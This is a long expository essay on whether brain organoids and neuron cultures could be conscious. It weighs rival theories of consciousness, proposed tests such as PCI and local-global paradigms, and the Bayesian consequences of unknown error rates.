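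Semir Zeki's theory of "microconsciousness" ties consciousness to much smaller parts of the brain. Zeki noted that damage to one visual area can remove colour from a person's experience but leave motion, while damage to another can do the reverse. People also perceive a change in colour slightly before a simultaneous change in direction of motion. He concluded that each area produces its own small experience and that the brain combines these experiences only later. If he is right, a single cortical area could be conscious, and an organoid would not have to become part of an assembloid to be conscious. However, the areas he studied were specialized for features of the world and belonged to people who had spent years looking at it. Present cortical organoids have no mature colour or motion area.

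### The brainstem and the living body

Other theories place the source of consciousness below the cortex. The neuroscientist Björn Merker pointed out that children born with almost no cortex are still awake and react to people with apparent pleasure or distress. He argued that basic consciousness depends on the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem, which combines information about the body's needs and the surroundings so that an animal can decide what to do next.

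ETV Bharat's *Could Consciousness Begin Deep In The Brain?* (2026) describes a related hypothesis by Marshall Devor and Mark Baron. They suggest that the cortex processes most of the information in an experience, while brainstem circuits make it felt. People with extensive damage to the cortex usually still feel pain, but damage to particular parts of the brainstem consistently causes coma.

Brainstem damage would cause coma whether the brainstem produces experience itself or only keeps the cortex awake while the cortex produces it, so the coma is weaker evidence than it first seems. The sleep-like activity of the children's isolated hemispheres also fits both explanations. The survival of pain after cortical injury is harder to explain if pain depends on the cortex, although few injuries destroy the cortex completely.

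If consciousness comes from the brainstem, a flat culture or an organoid of cortex is not conscious, however large or old it is. In *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, Birch (2024) compares current organoids to brain-dead humans, who also lack a functioning brainstem and are by consensus not sentient. This comparison does not require accepting the brainstem theories. Birch adds that there are already warning signs that research could produce sentience in the near future.

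Annie Kathuria told Undark that her laboratory was growing about 500 to 600 organoids, including brainstem organoids about a millimetre wide. The midbrain is part of the brainstem, and Birch and Heather Browning have suggested that, on Merker's theory, a functioning midbrain organoid would give grounds for suspecting consciousness. Croxford and Bayne reply that in Merker's theory the midbrain produces consciousness by combining information about a body and its surroundings, so similar tissue without that information would not be enough.

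Some theories hold that consciousness requires a living body as well as a brain. Anil Seth, for example, argues that consciousness is rooted in the brain's regulation of the body, including its heartbeat and chemistry. In a biological computing system, a machine regulates the conditions that keep the neurons alive. An engineer could in principle let the neurons control their own oxygen supply through their firing and send them signals about the oxygen level, but it is unclear whether this would count as having a body to regulate.

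The table gives a reasonable reading of each theory's verdict, although its supporters might disagree about details.

| Theory | Flat culture | Organoid of one region | Large assembloid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated information | Probably slightly conscious | Probably slightly conscious | Probably conscious, perhaps as several separate systems |
| Global neuronal workspace | No | No | Only if specialized regions share and use information |
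| Recurrent processing | Only if loops alone are enough | Only if loops alone are enough | Possible if feedback binds sensory features |
| Higher-order | No | No | Only if one part represents another's states |
| Brainstem | No | Possible only for working brainstem tissue | Possible if it includes working brainstem tissue |
| Living body | No | No | Only if it regulates a body |
| Microconsciousness | No | Possible if it works like a specialized area | Possible in each specialized area |

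Most of these theories count against consciousness in a flat culture. This agreement is some evidence, because their supporters disagree about nearly everything else. It is weaker than agreement among independent theories would be, because these theories rely on much the same data from human brains. Their implications for assembloids are mostly conditional, and nobody has shown that an existing assembloid meets the conditions.

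### A contest between two theories

A judgment about whether tissue is conscious can be no more reliable than the theory behind it, so it matters how well the theories perform when tested on people. The Cogitate Consortium, which Scientific American describes as a group of 12 laboratories, tested integrated information theory and the global neuronal workspace against each other. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree beforehand on an experiment and on what each theory predicts. Tononi and Dehaene co-authored the paper, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025), but the consortium that ran the study was committed to neither theory.

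The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes. Each image was easy to see and appeared for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and participants pressed a button when they saw a particular target. The researchers recorded brain activity with functional MRI, with sensors that detect the brain's magnetic fields, or with electrodes already implanted in the brains of epilepsy patients. They looked for activity that reflected what a person was seeing and for how long.

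| Prediction about | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content of experience appears | In the back of the cortex: confirmed | In the prefrontal cortex: confirmed for an image's category, but largely not for its orientation |
| How long activity lasts | As long as the image is visible: confirmed in some areas | Ignition when the image appears and again when it disappears: the second was generally missing |
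| Which areas synchronize | Areas in the back of the cortex, for as long as the image is visible: not found | Frontal and visual areas, briefly: partly confirmed |

Scientific American calls the result "effectively a draw". An important prediction of each theory failed. Integrated information theory explains experience by how parts of a network affect one another, so the back of the cortex should have stayed synchronized while the person saw the image. According to the workspace theory, conscious content changes when the workspace ignites, so the workspace should have ignited again when the image disappeared.

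Supporters of either theory can explain away its failed predictions. The electrodes may have covered too little of the cortex to detect the synchronization, and a participant who had already recognized a face may not have noticed exactly when it vanished. Both explanations are possible, but they are less convincing because the same people had agreed to the predictions beforehand.

These failures affect verdicts about tissue in opposite ways. Integrated information theory is the main theoretical reason to think that a simple culture is conscious, so evidence against the theory makes this less likely. The workspace theory is a reason to deny consciousness to tissue that cannot ignite, but if people can consciously see an image disappear without a second ignition, the absence of ignition in an organoid is weaker evidence that the organoid is unconscious. Neither change should be large, because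 every participant was awake and saw the images clearly, so the experiment examined where and how conscious content appears in the brain. It did not test whether Φ or a workspace is what makes a system conscious.

### Two arguments against consciousness in organoids

Croxford and Bayne think researchers have to answer two questions together: what consciousness is and which systems have it. They reject the idea of settling the first question and then using the answer to settle the second. Instead, researchers start with a rough list of conscious and unconscious systems, use it to develop a theory, and then use the theory to correct the list. Croxford and Bayne also object that researchers don't agree on a theory. A recent review counted 22 neurobiological theories, and the number is growing. A researcher can apply a favourite theory to an organoid, but people who reject the theory have no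 reason to accept the result.

They look instead for constraints that a wide range of theories share, and apply these constraints to what they call disembodied organoids, which have no sensory input or motor output. They deliberately leave aside tissue connected to a computer or robot.

Croxford and Bayne's first constraint is embodiment. They argue that only a brain that has had a body and has interacted with the world has a genuine chance of being conscious. In their view, this is consistent with the fact that people dream and that surgeons can produce experiences by stimulating the cortex directly, because these experiences occur in brains with a long history of seeing and moving. They compare consciousness to reading. Someone who had never encountered text could conceivably be able to read, but in practice everyone who can read has spent a long time with words.

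Evidence from development supports the comparison. Early connections between neurons need pruning and strengthening, which depend partly on activity from the senses and muscles. If a person is born with cataracts and has them removed after the age of ten, some aspects of her vision stay poor for life, whereas someone who develops cataracts as an adult and has them removed decades later sees normally at once. Croxford and Bayne infer that tissue without any input is unlikely ever to develop the organization that consciousness requires. They acknowledge that supporters of integrated information theory need not accept this constraint.

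Another part of their case is weaker. They point out that nobody has obtained behaviour indicating consciousness from a disembodied brain, but a disembodied brain cannot behave, so this would be true whether or not it was conscious. The evidence from cataract patients avoids this problem, because the patients can describe what they see, but it shows only that missing input impairs a particular sense. The patients were conscious throughout, and their brains received plenty of other input.

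The other constraint is representation. Croxford and Bayne say that both first-order theories, such as the workspace theory, and higher-order theories assume that only systems with representations can be conscious. A pattern that happens to match something is a representation only if someone or something treats it as one. Seaweed that drifted into the shape of the word "dragon", for example, would not by itself be a word. In their terms, a system has to consume representations as well as produce them. They think it extremely unlikely that anything in a current disembodied organoid does this, and they add that people should worry more about laptops, which clearly do have representations.

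This argument adds a reason to discount the match between an organoid's activity and a premature baby's. The baby's brain may use a burst of firing to adjust a movement or respond to a touch, while similar activity in the organoid may only cause more activity. But the argument depends on the assumption that every conscious state represents something. A bare feeling of being awake might not represent anything, and integrated information theory does not explain experience by what a state represents.

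### What a closed loop changes

The Pong cultures received information about a ball and moved a paddle, so they were not disembodied in Croxford and Bayne's sense. Their conclusions about organoids therefore do not apply to these cultures, and neither do some of the reasons behind them. Croxford and Bayne write that neural states can support consciousness only if they have had to adapt either to regulating a body or to tracking regularities in the environment. The Pong cultures did not regulate a body, but they seemed to adapt to a regularity, since their firing became slightly better at returning the ball.

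A stricter version of the constraint would still exclude them. The evidence about cataracts concerns years of rich input at the right stage of development, whereas the Pong cultures received sparse input in short sessions. Zhou and colleagues' networks also matured before they encountered a task. Researchers could change this by keeping tissue in a closed loop from its first weeks. The embodiment argument would then depend on how much interaction is enough, which neither the reading analogy nor the cataract evidence establishes.

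Representation is harder to judge, because the experimenters' software also interprets the neurons' activity. In the Braille experiment, only the software used the differences between the organoids' responses. In Pong, the software counted firing in one region as "up". But the pulses that encoded the ball's position also affected how the neurons fired, and the resulting hit or miss affected how they responded later. If the improvement was real learning, the tissue itself may have begun to use some patterns of input to guide action.

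That would be a very simple representation. If the standard is low enough for the Pong cultures to meet, a thermostat meets it too, so meeting it is very little evidence of consciousness. Both constraints are requirements for consciousness, and a system could satisfy them while lacking everything else consciousness requires. A closed loop therefore removes two reasons for confidence that the tissue is unconscious, but gives little reason to think it is conscious.

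### The argument from natural development

Wood and colleagues think scientists have been too quick to dismiss consciousness in organoids, even those without input. They limit their argument to assembloids and to organoids that develop several regions, because an organoid with only one region may lack the connections between regions that some theories require. They do not claim that any existing organoid is conscious.

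As part of their case, Wood and colleagues point out that many scientists once doubted that the processes of human brain development could take place outside an embryo, and organoids proved them wrong. Other obstacles are shrinking as laboratories develop blood vessels, add missing immune cells and keep tissue alive for longer. Markers of regions that researchers associate with consciousness, such as the prefrontal cortex, already appear in organoids without any sensory input, though they are scattered and lack the layered structure of a brain. Wood and colleagues take this as evidence against the claim that such networks need a body to develop.

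Wood and colleagues also argue by analogy with other organs. Heart cells grown into an organoid begin to beat once they are mature enough, without anyone adding the rhythm. Brain organoids likewise develop many features of brains by themselves. The researchers ask what principle would allow all these functions to emerge but exclude consciousness. On their view, scientists who improve the growing conditions would be removing obstacles to consciousness rather than creating it.

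But the comparison with the heart can support either side. A heart organoid beats but does not circulate blood, which also requires vessels and a body. Croxford and Bayne in effect think that consciousness is like circulation, so healthy tissue could still lack something that only a larger system provides. Under integrated information theory, consciousness is more like beating, and mature tissue may produce it unaided. Organoid development so far fits both views, since the functions that have appeared are mostly ones that a local network can perform.

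Wood and colleagues are also too confident in claiming that nearly all current theories predict consciousness in organoids. They mention one exception, a theory based on how the brain tracks its environment, but most of the theories in the table above impose conditions that no organoid is known to meet. They have better support for their more modest conclusion that many of the limitations scientists cite are technical, and that a technical limitation in 2026 may be gone in ten years.

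### Four "ba" and a "bu"

Lucia Melloni, a senior member of the Cogitate Consortium, and Dehaene have since proposed testing organoids with an adapted version of the local-global experiment, which Tristan Bekinschtein, Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and their colleagues published in 2009. The original experiment used short tones, but it is easier to explain with syllables.

A volunteer hears "ba ba ba ba bu" many times. The "bu" differs from the sounds just before it, so it breaks a local pattern, but after a while the volunteer expects it. Then, about one time in five, she hears "ba ba ba ba ba" instead. The last sound matches the ones before it, but it breaks the global pattern, which spans several sequences. In other parts of the experiment, five identical sounds are usual and the "bu" is rare.

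The two kinds of surprise produce different responses in the EEG. A local change produces the mismatch negativity, an early response that comes mainly from the auditory cortex. It occurs even when people are concentrating on something else, and can persist in unconscious patients. A global change produces the P3b, which begins about 300 milliseconds after the unexpected sound and involves much more of the brain. In the original study, the P3b appeared only in volunteers who were paying attention and had noticed the pattern. Volunteers who were busy with a visual task and did not notice the pattern still showed the mismatch negativity.

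Workspace theorists attribute the difference to memory. To detect the local change, the brain only has to compare a sound with the one a fraction of a second before it. To detect the global change, it has to keep a representation of the whole sequence for several seconds and compare the next sequence with it, which these theorists think consciousness makes possible.

The results in patients are encouraging but mixed. The 2009 study included eight patients who could not communicate, and only those with signs of consciousness showed the global response. In a 2011 study of 22 patients in a vegetative state, two had the response, and both began to show behavioural signs of consciousness within days. As with the test of imagining tennis, a negative result means little, because someone who is awake but bored may not notice the pattern.

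A more serious problem emerged in 2015, when another group found brain responses to global changes in 10 of 24 patients in a coma after cardiac arrest, some of whom were sedated and cooled at the time. The group used a different statistical method, which searched the whole EEG for any difference between usual and unusual sequences. Naccache and colleagues replied that the patients' brains might have been sensitive to simpler statistical regularities in the sounds. If that is right, the typical P3b may still indicate consciousness, but researchers cannot treat every response to a rare sequence as equivalent to a P3b.

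Even in healthy people, the meaning of the P3b is uncertain. Later experiments found that it can be absent when people clearly see something irrelevant to their task, so it may reflect what they do with an experience afterwards. The Brighter Side of News' *As AI systems evolve could they really become conscious?* describes a broader argument by Hakwan Lau and colleagues that many experiments on consciousness may measure information processing rather than consciousness.

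### Electrical pulses in place of syllables

Croxford and Bayne wrote in 2024 that researchers could not use this test on disembodied organoids, because such tissue cannot process sounds. Melloni and Dehaene propose avoiding this problem by stimulating the tissue directly. Their proposal appeared in *Neuron* on 11 November 2026, in a special issue on brain organoids. In *Wie man testen kann, ob Gehirn-Organoide Bewusstsein besitzen*, Weiler (2026) quotes Melloni as saying she does not currently assume organoids are conscious, but finds it conceivable that future ones could be, because the technology is developing so quickly.

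According to Channel Five, a Russian broadcaster, the proposal contains eight tests of varying difficulty. Researchers would repeatedly send an organoid a sequence of electrical pulses, then change the sequence and measure whether the tissue's activity reflects the change. They would look especially for a response when an expected pulse does not arrive. Some of the processes tested are associated with consciousness in people. The characteristic responses in several tests would be a reason to investigate an organoid's abilities further, but Melloni and Dehaene do not claim that they would prove consciousness.

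Tests of differing difficulty are used because neuronal fatigue alone can produce what looks like detection of a local change. Suppose a pulse at electrode A replaces "ba" and a pulse at electrode B replaces "bu". After four pulses at A, the neurons around A may be temporarily less responsive, while those around B are not. A pulse at B would then produce a stronger response than a fifth pulse at A.

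Fatigue can even mimic the detection of a global change. If AAAAB is the usual sequence and AAAAA makes up one in five, electrode B delivers four of every 25 pulses. When the proportions are reversed, it delivers only one. The neurons around B have then had more rest, so they may respond more strongly to the rare AAAAB even if the tissue has learned nothing about sequences. A strong response to a rare AAAAA would be more informative. Electrode A delivers 21 of every 25 pulses when AAAAA is rare and 24 when it is usual, so fatigue should make much less difference. Fatigue is a realistic concern because repeated stimulation greatly weakened the responses of two of the organoids that Nadimi and colleagues studied.

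Omitting a pulse removes most of this problem. If the tissue responds when a pulse was due, fatigue cannot be the whole explanation, because there was no new pulse for rested neurons to respond to. The network must have retained some trace of the earlier timing.

But such a trace can be very simple. In 2007, Greg Schwartz, Michael Berry and their colleagues showed regular flashes of light to isolated retinas from salamanders and mice. When they left out a flash, some cells fired at about the time it was due. A retina has no cortex or brainstem, and few people would consider it conscious. Responding to one omission in a regular series is therefore weak evidence of consciousness. A more demanding test would need a pattern that a local circuit could not follow simply by keeping time.

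A strong result would also persuade supporters of some theories more than others. For a workspace theorist, a response to a global change matters most if the information has spread between specialized regions and remained available for several seconds. A supporter of integrated information theory could accept the same result but still want to know how the tissue was connected, since Φ does not depend on whether the tissue recognizes sequences. Higher-order theories would also require the tissue to represent its own detection of the change.

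## Whether a measure made for people is valid for tissue in a dish

The isolated retinas suggest that a response that accompanies consciousness in people may occur without it in simpler tissue. This is the difficulty with step 3 of the inference, the claim that a quantity that tracks consciousness in people also tracks it in tissue in a dish.

Doctors usually check a new test against a better one. They can compare a blood test for cancer with a biopsy and count how often the blood test misses a tumour or finds one that isn't there. Consciousness researchers use people's reports roughly as doctors use biopsies, but a culture cannot report anything. Bayne, Seth and colleagues point out in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (2024) that if researchers had an independent way to tell which systems are conscious, they would not need a test.

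### Error rates depend on what is being tested

Bayne and colleagues use the term "test for consciousness" for any procedure meant to show whether a system has subjective experience. They describe a test by its target population and by three properties in that population. Its sensitivity is the share of conscious systems it detects. Its specificity is high if it rarely gives a positive result for an unconscious system. Rational confidence is how well the evidence supports the estimates of sensitivity and specificity.

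A test that is accurate in one population can be inaccurate in another. A patient who follows commands is almost certainly conscious. Some AI systems also follow commands, but Bayne and colleagues think it would be implausible to treat this as reliable evidence of consciousness. Similarly, PCI's near-perfect record with people who can talk does not provide an error rate for cultures.

Researchers can partly check a patient's score against the patient's later recovery. Bayne and colleagues note that the relevant outcome is less clear for an infant or an animal. For an organoid there is no obvious candidate, because it will not later report any experiences.

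Their tests also assess whether a system is conscious now, not whether it can be conscious at all. A person in dreamless sleep would correctly fail them, and an organoid in a sleep-like state might fail for the same reason.

### Extending a test by degrees

Bayne and colleagues discuss three ways to justify a test, one of which is to argue that it is a variant of a test people already accept. Doctors accept squeezing a hand on request as a sign of consciousness, so they have reason to accept imagining tennis on request too. This argument does not help with tissue, because there is no accepted test for tissue that a new test could be a variant of.

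Another way is to derive the test from a theory of consciousness. But theories disagree, and the reasoning can be circular. Suppose researchers trust the test with unexpected sound sequences because the workspace theory supports it, and trust the workspace theory partly because conscious patients pass the test. Each then depends on the other for support.

Bayne and colleagues prefer the iterative natural kind strategy. A natural kind is a category that reflects how the world is structured rather than what people care about. Gold is a natural kind, but weeds are not, since a weed is a plant that someone doesn't want. If consciousness is a natural kind, conscious systems share an underlying nature, and researchers can gradually discover it.

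This strategy is modeled on the history of the thermometer. People began with their own sense of hot and cold and built instruments that mostly agreed with it. The instruments turned out to be more consistent than that sense, so people began using them to correct it. A deep cellar feels warm in winter and cool in summer, but a thermometer shows that its temperature hardly changes.

For consciousness, the procedure would go like this:

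1. Researchers start with healthy adults, who can report their experiences, and find out which tests agree with the reports and with one another.
2. They apply these tests to a neighbouring population, such as people who are asleep, sedated or unresponsive after a brain injury. They check whether the tests still agree, and may add new ones.
3. They use the results to revise their confidence in each test, including its use on healthy adults.
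4. They move on to a population that is less like healthy adults, starting from the revised levels of confidence.

Tests of consciousness would reach organoids late, because Bayne and colleagues place organoids, AI systems and xenobots (small artificial organisms made from animal cells) clearly further from the agreed cases than any human patient, infant or closely related animal. They think researchers can try a test on an organoid before fully validating it in people and animals. A laboratory may therefore measure PCI in an organoid today, but it should have little confidence in what the value implies about consciousness.

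How far organoids are from human adults depends on how researchers measure distance. Bayne and colleagues mention that a newborn baby is closer to an adult than an octopus is by some measures and further away by others. Organoids are made of human cells, so they are genetically closer to a person than a mouse is. But a mouse has a whole brain that controls a body, and in this respect it is much closer. Bayne and colleagues hope that research into the mechanisms of consciousness will show which kind of distance matters, but researchers would need some of that knowledge before they could plan the path.

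### Whether animals should come first

Brown, Paul and Birch, in *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals* (2024), accept the general strategy but object to the order. They read the proposal as leaving most animals until after coma patients and even AI systems, and they call that delay a massive misstep. Researchers can apply many tests to animals, in many species and at different ages, so studying animals is a good way to find out which tests agree. Brown and colleagues list tests of learning, decision-making, planning, something like self-report, and dream-like sleep.

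Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024), in *Animals and the iterative natural kind strategy*, reply that they never proposed leaving animals until last. But they insist on starting with people, because researchers first validated each of the animal tests in people. Scientists associate one phase of sleep with dreaming, for example, only because people described their dreams when they woke from it. They also argue that Brown and colleagues rely on a ranking too, because their first phase would include "a wide range" of animals but not all of them.

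The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest, and on both views organoids are far from the people PCI was made for. The dispute still matters for tissue, because animals could fill part of that gap. Researchers can place the same type of electrode array on a flat culture, a slice of rat cortex and the cortex of a living rat, which they can test both awake and anaesthetized. If PCI measured this way did not differ between an awake rat and an anaesthetized one, researchers would have no reason to trust it in a culture.

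Trace conditioning, in which a short gap separates two stimuli, is one of the animal tests that might also work in a dish. The blinking experiment used such a gap, and only the volunteers who noticed the connection between the sound and the puff of air learned. In a dish, researchers could replace these stimuli with electrical pulses at two sites. Tests that require an animal to explore a maze or choose between foods have no obvious equivalent.

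A more basic objection to the strategy is that consciousness may not be a single natural kind. It might depend on one mechanism in people and a different one elsewhere, in which case tests developed on people would miss it. Bayne and colleagues consider this objection serious, but respond that there is so far no evidence of several kinds, and that measures of complexity have worked well across sleep, anaesthesia and coma. But all those states occur in human brains, so the success of these measures is little evidence about other systems.

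### Consciousness or information processing?

The path starts with healthy adults, so a mistake made there would affect every later stage. Vincent Taschereau-Dumouchel, Jun Seo Hwang, Hakwan Lau and Joseph LeDoux think researchers may have made one. In the abstract of "The Ethical Impasse of Current Consciousness Science" (*Neuron*, May 2026), they claim that most of the markers behind recent statements about animals, fetuses, organoids and AI track a general capacity for processing information rather than subjective experience. The abstract appears in Neuroscience News' *Can Neuroscience Measure True AI Consciousness?*

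The criticism concerns a standard type of experiment, in which researchers compare brain activity when a person sees something with activity when she does not. According to AlphaGalileo's *Can AI Really Be Conscious?*, the paper discusses three popular ways of doing this:

- In visual masking, a picture appears very briefly and a second pattern follows at once, so that the person sees only the pattern.
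- In binocular rivalry, one eye receives a picture of a face, say, and the other a picture of a house. The person sees the face for a few seconds, then the house, then the face again, although the pictures do not change.
- In threshold detection, a stimulus is so faint that the person notices it only some of the time.

In all three kinds of experiment, the unseen stimulus usually has less effect on the brain. A mask disrupts the processing of the picture as well as the experience of it. When a person in a rivalry experiment sees the house, her brain also processes the face less, for example by doing less to recognize what category of thing it is. A faint stimulus may go unnoticed because the signal was weaker that time. The difference in brain activity therefore combines a difference in experience with a difference in processing, which makes it hard for researchers to tell which one they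 are measuring.

A better comparison would keep the processing the same and change only the experience. Lau and colleagues recommend studying patients whose conditions approximate this. The Asia Business Daily's *Expanding Debate Over Consciousness in AI, Animals, and Organoids Raises Methodological Concerns* describes people with blindsight, who have damage to the visual cortex and say they see nothing, but can avoid obstacles or correctly guess where an object is. In a related condition, hemispatial neglect, people are unaware of part of their visual field, but information from it still influences their behaviour.

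These patients show that a person can process some information without reporting any experience of it. But they are an imperfect comparison because the injury usually impairs processing too. Some researchers also suspect that people with blindsight have faint experiences they hesitate to call seeing.

A similar doubt applies to PCI, although PCI does not come from experiments with masks or rival pictures. Brown and colleagues ask whether it tracks experience or functional states, such as coma, sleep and wakefulness, that could occur with or without experience. PCI was high in people who dreamed under ketamine and could not react to their surroundings, which answers part of this question. But a brain that produces a long, vivid dream is also processing a lot of information. To separate experience from information processing, researchers would need people whose brains process information richly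 while they experience nothing, and nobody has identified such a state.

Confusing information processing with experience is a particularly serious problem for biological computing systems, because engineers choose cultures, stimulation patterns and chip designs that process information better. A marker that tracks processing would therefore rise as the systems improved, whether or not any experience appeared.

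The paper seems to have had no published reply by October 2026. Brown and colleagues had already answered a similar worry in 2024. They advised researchers not to abandon a test just because they can't be sure at the outset that it tracks consciousness, and to study which tests give similar results and why. This is sensible advice, but agreement between tests cannot settle the issue alone, because tests that all tracked information processing rather than consciousness would agree just as well. Patients with blindsight matter because researchers also need cases in which processing and experience differ, so that one occurs without the other.

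The philosopher Francis Fallon and the psychologist Michael Pitts also think the search for the neural basis of consciousness has run into trouble, but they blame the assumption that waking experience is a continuous stream (*Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness*, The Transmitter, 2026). If they are right, researchers may have classified some moments as conscious that were not, which would be an error in the human benchmark itself.

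Lau and colleagues do not claim that organoids are unconscious. If a marker does not isolate experience, a positive result is weaker evidence for consciousness, but the system may still be conscious. They also warn that poorly supported claims about animal minds in the late nineteenth century led to a backlash, and psychologists then avoided the subject of consciousness for decades. That history is a reason for scientists to be careful in public, but it is not evidence about what an organoid experiences.

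### Objections to looking for similarities

Most proposals for assessing organoids involve looking for features that accompany consciousness in human brains. *Moral considerability of brain organoids from the perspective of computational architecture* (Boyd, 2024) collects three objections to this approach.

The most practical problem is that organoids vary widely. Their development depends on how a laboratory grows them, and it can diverge from that of a normal brain. An indicator that works in brains with the usual anatomy may not work in tissue that has organized itself differently.

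Boyd also points out that it is hard to tell which brain activity belongs to consciousness and which is background. Philosophers call this the boundary problem. It exists even for normal brains, and variation between organoids makes it worse because researchers cannot rely on the usual landmarks.

A feature may not have the same psychological role in two systems that developed differently. A structure that supports consciousness in an adult human could do something else in an organoid, which would lead to a false positive. An organoid could also be conscious through a structure that has no human counterpart, and a search for similarities would miss it.

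These objections weaken a similarity as evidence but don't make it worthless. People's confidence that a mouse feels pain also comes partly from similarities between its nervous system and theirs. But a mouse shares many features with people at once, including behaviour, while an organoid shares only a few isolated ones.

As an alternative, Boyd proposes looking at how information flows through the tissue. The idea comes from a theory by Andrew Barron, Marta Halina and Colin Klein about the evolution of cognition. They distinguish five architectures, each of which makes new abilities possible:

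| Architecture | Found in | How information flows | Examples of abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralized | Hydras, jellyfish | Mostly between neighbours | Getting used to a repeated stimulus |
| Centralized | Nematode worms | Mainly forwards, to a central controller | Combining several senses in learning |
| Recurrent | Insects | Also backwards, to earlier stages | Working memory, selective attention |
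| Laminated | Mammals, birds | In loops between many systems that work in parallel | Predicting the consequences of actions |
| Reflective | Humans | Along routes that the system changes to suit the task | Perhaps symbolic language |

A laboratory would first work out which architecture an organoid has, then predict what it could do and test the prediction. Boyd thinks flat cultures resemble the decentralized type. In some organoids activity flows in a consistent direction, so in a closed loop they might behave like animals with a centralized architecture. On Boyd's hypothesis, the pattern typical of insects may be the minimum for sentience, and Boyd knows of no organoid that shows it.

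This approach has two advantages. It does not require an organoid to resemble a human brain, and its predictions can be tested and found wrong. Boyd anticipates the objection that it merely looks for a different similarity, and replies that researchers can use an architecture to form hypotheses about abilities, whereas PCI is only a correlate of consciousness in people. That reply is fair for abilities. But to infer consciousness from an ability, researchers still have to compare the organoid with an animal and decide whether that animal is conscious, which is disputed for insects and worms.

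The argument by Lau and colleagues also applies to this approach, because an architecture determines what information a system can process. Even a complete map of how information flows through the system would not settle whether the processing comes with experience. Such a map is also hard to produce. Boyd leaves open how to assign an architecture to a particular organoid, and when Nadimi and colleagues tried to follow a signal through organoids step by step, nearly the whole network fired at once.

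### Electrodes, network size and cut-offs

Even if PCI were valid in principle for any neural tissue, the hardware would make it difficult for a laboratory to obtain a value comparable to those measured in people.

The number of electrodes affects PCI because fewer electrodes produce a shorter string, and short strings score too high. With FinalSpark's eight electrodes and the hundred time steps that Colombi and colleagues used, the matrix would have only 800 entries. An alternating string of 800 digits scores about 0.036, roughly 70 times as high as an equally regular string of 100,000 digits.

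The spacing of the electrodes also affects the score. Two electrodes that are very close together may detect the same neurons, which makes two rows of the matrix nearly identical and lowers the score. If they are far apart, they miss the neurons in between, and activity that spread smoothly from one to the other may look like two unrelated events.

Network size raises a more serious question. In a patient, PCI reflects communication between areas that are centimetres apart and do different jobs. The electrodes in the rat experiment covered about 1.4 millimetres, which in a person would be a tiny patch of a single area. If such a patch had a low PCI even in people who were awake, a low value in a culture would mean very little, and the same would be true of a high value if the patch had a high PCI even in deep sleep. Researchers may be able to test this in epilepsy patients, who can say what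 they experience and sometimes have small grids of electrodes implanted by surgeons.

The stimulus also differs, and there is no obvious way to match the strength of an electrical pulse to a culture with that of a magnetic pulse to a brain. A laboratory's choice of strength could unintentionally determine the result, because a sparse response can inflate the score and a burst across the whole network can lower it.

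The 0.31 cut-off comes from people who could communicate. Organoids mostly resemble the brain before or soon after birth, and researchers cannot set a cut-off in the same way for fetuses or newborns, who cannot report anything. Without a cut-off, an organoid's PCI has no clear meaning. People in deep sleep and under anaesthesia also have a PCI above zero, so a positive value is not in itself a sign of consciousness. This counts against Boyd's claim that the positive PCI of cell cultures would indicate a non-negligible level of consciousness.

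### What an unknown error rate does to a result

Bayes' theorem shows how much a test result should change someone's mind. It needs three numbers: the probability of consciousness before the test (*p*), the test's sensitivity (*s*) and its false-positive rate (*f*). After a positive result, the probability is:

P(conscious | positive) = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

The figures in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for tissue. Suppose that 1% of organoids of some type are conscious, and that a test detects 95% of the conscious ones and gives a false positive for 5% of the others. If a laboratory tests 10,000 organoids, 95 of the 100 conscious ones and 495 of the 9,900 others test positive. Only 95 of the 590 positive results are correct, so an organoid that tests positive has about a 16% chance of being conscious.

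Suppose that the 5% false positive rate came from studies of people, and that the actual rate in tissue is 50%, perhaps because the test responds to any well-connected network. There would be 4,950 false positives and the same 95 true positives. The probability after a positive result would be about 2%, hardly more than before the test.

A laboratory would not know which of these false-positive rates applies. If it considered them equally likely before seeing the result, it should average them, which gives a rate of 27.5% and a probability of about 3%. Averaging the two probabilities, 16% and 2%, would give 9%, which is too high because a positive result is itself evidence for the higher false-positive rate.

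A negative result is weak evidence against consciousness if the test misses most conscious tissue. Suppose that a test detects only 40% of conscious tissue, much as the imagery tests missed most of the patients who could follow commands, and gives false positives for 5% of tissue that isn't conscious. If 100 of 10,000 organoids are conscious, 60 of those 100 would test negative, along with 9,405 of the others. A negative result would therefore lower the probability of consciousness only from 1% to about 0.6%.

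| Illustrative test | Result | Probability of consciousness (1% before the test) |
|---|---|---|
| Detects 95%, false positives 5% | Positive | 16% |
| Detects 95%, false positives 50% | Positive | 2% |
| Detects 95%, false positives either 5% or 50% | Positive | 3% |
| Detects 40%, false positives 5% | Negative | 0.6% |

The measured score could be the same in the first three rows, but the probability differs by a factor of eight because the rows assume different values for an error rate that nobody knows. Measuring PCI in an organoid more precisely or repeating the measurement would not reduce this uncertainty, since a test that responds to the wrong thing will do so every time. For now, finding out how often a test gives a positive result in tissue that is very unlikely to be conscious would be more useful than another score.

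The starting figure also matters. For a cortical organoid, it may be close to 100% for a supporter of integrated information theory and close to zero for a supporter of a brainstem theory, so the test would hardly change either person's mind. Bayne and colleagues acknowledge that good starting figures are hard to choose, but they see an advantage in having to state and justify them.

### When different kinds of evidence agree

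The available evidence includes several quite different things, and each has its own way of misleading people about tissue:

| Evidence | Its connection with consciousness in people | How it could mislead in tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Response to a pulse (PCI) | Higher when people report experiences | The electrodes, the network's size or the pulse may determine the score |
| Spontaneous activity | Slow waves are typical of deep sleep and anaesthesia | Simple networks also produce slow rhythms, and noise can look complex |
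| Learning in a closed loop | Some kinds seem to require awareness | Simple learning occurs without awareness |
| Response to an unexpected sequence | Unresponsive patients who show it often show other signs of awareness | Fatigue or simple timing may produce it |
| Regions and mature cells | Injuries show which regions consciousness depends on | A region may not work as it does in a brain |

All of the measures could indicate consciousness in a future assembloid that contains working brainstem tissue, responds to pulses in complex ways, detects changes in long sequences and learns tasks that people learn only with awareness. A flat culture with slow bursts, a simple response to a pulse and no specialized regions shows little sign of consciousness on any of them.

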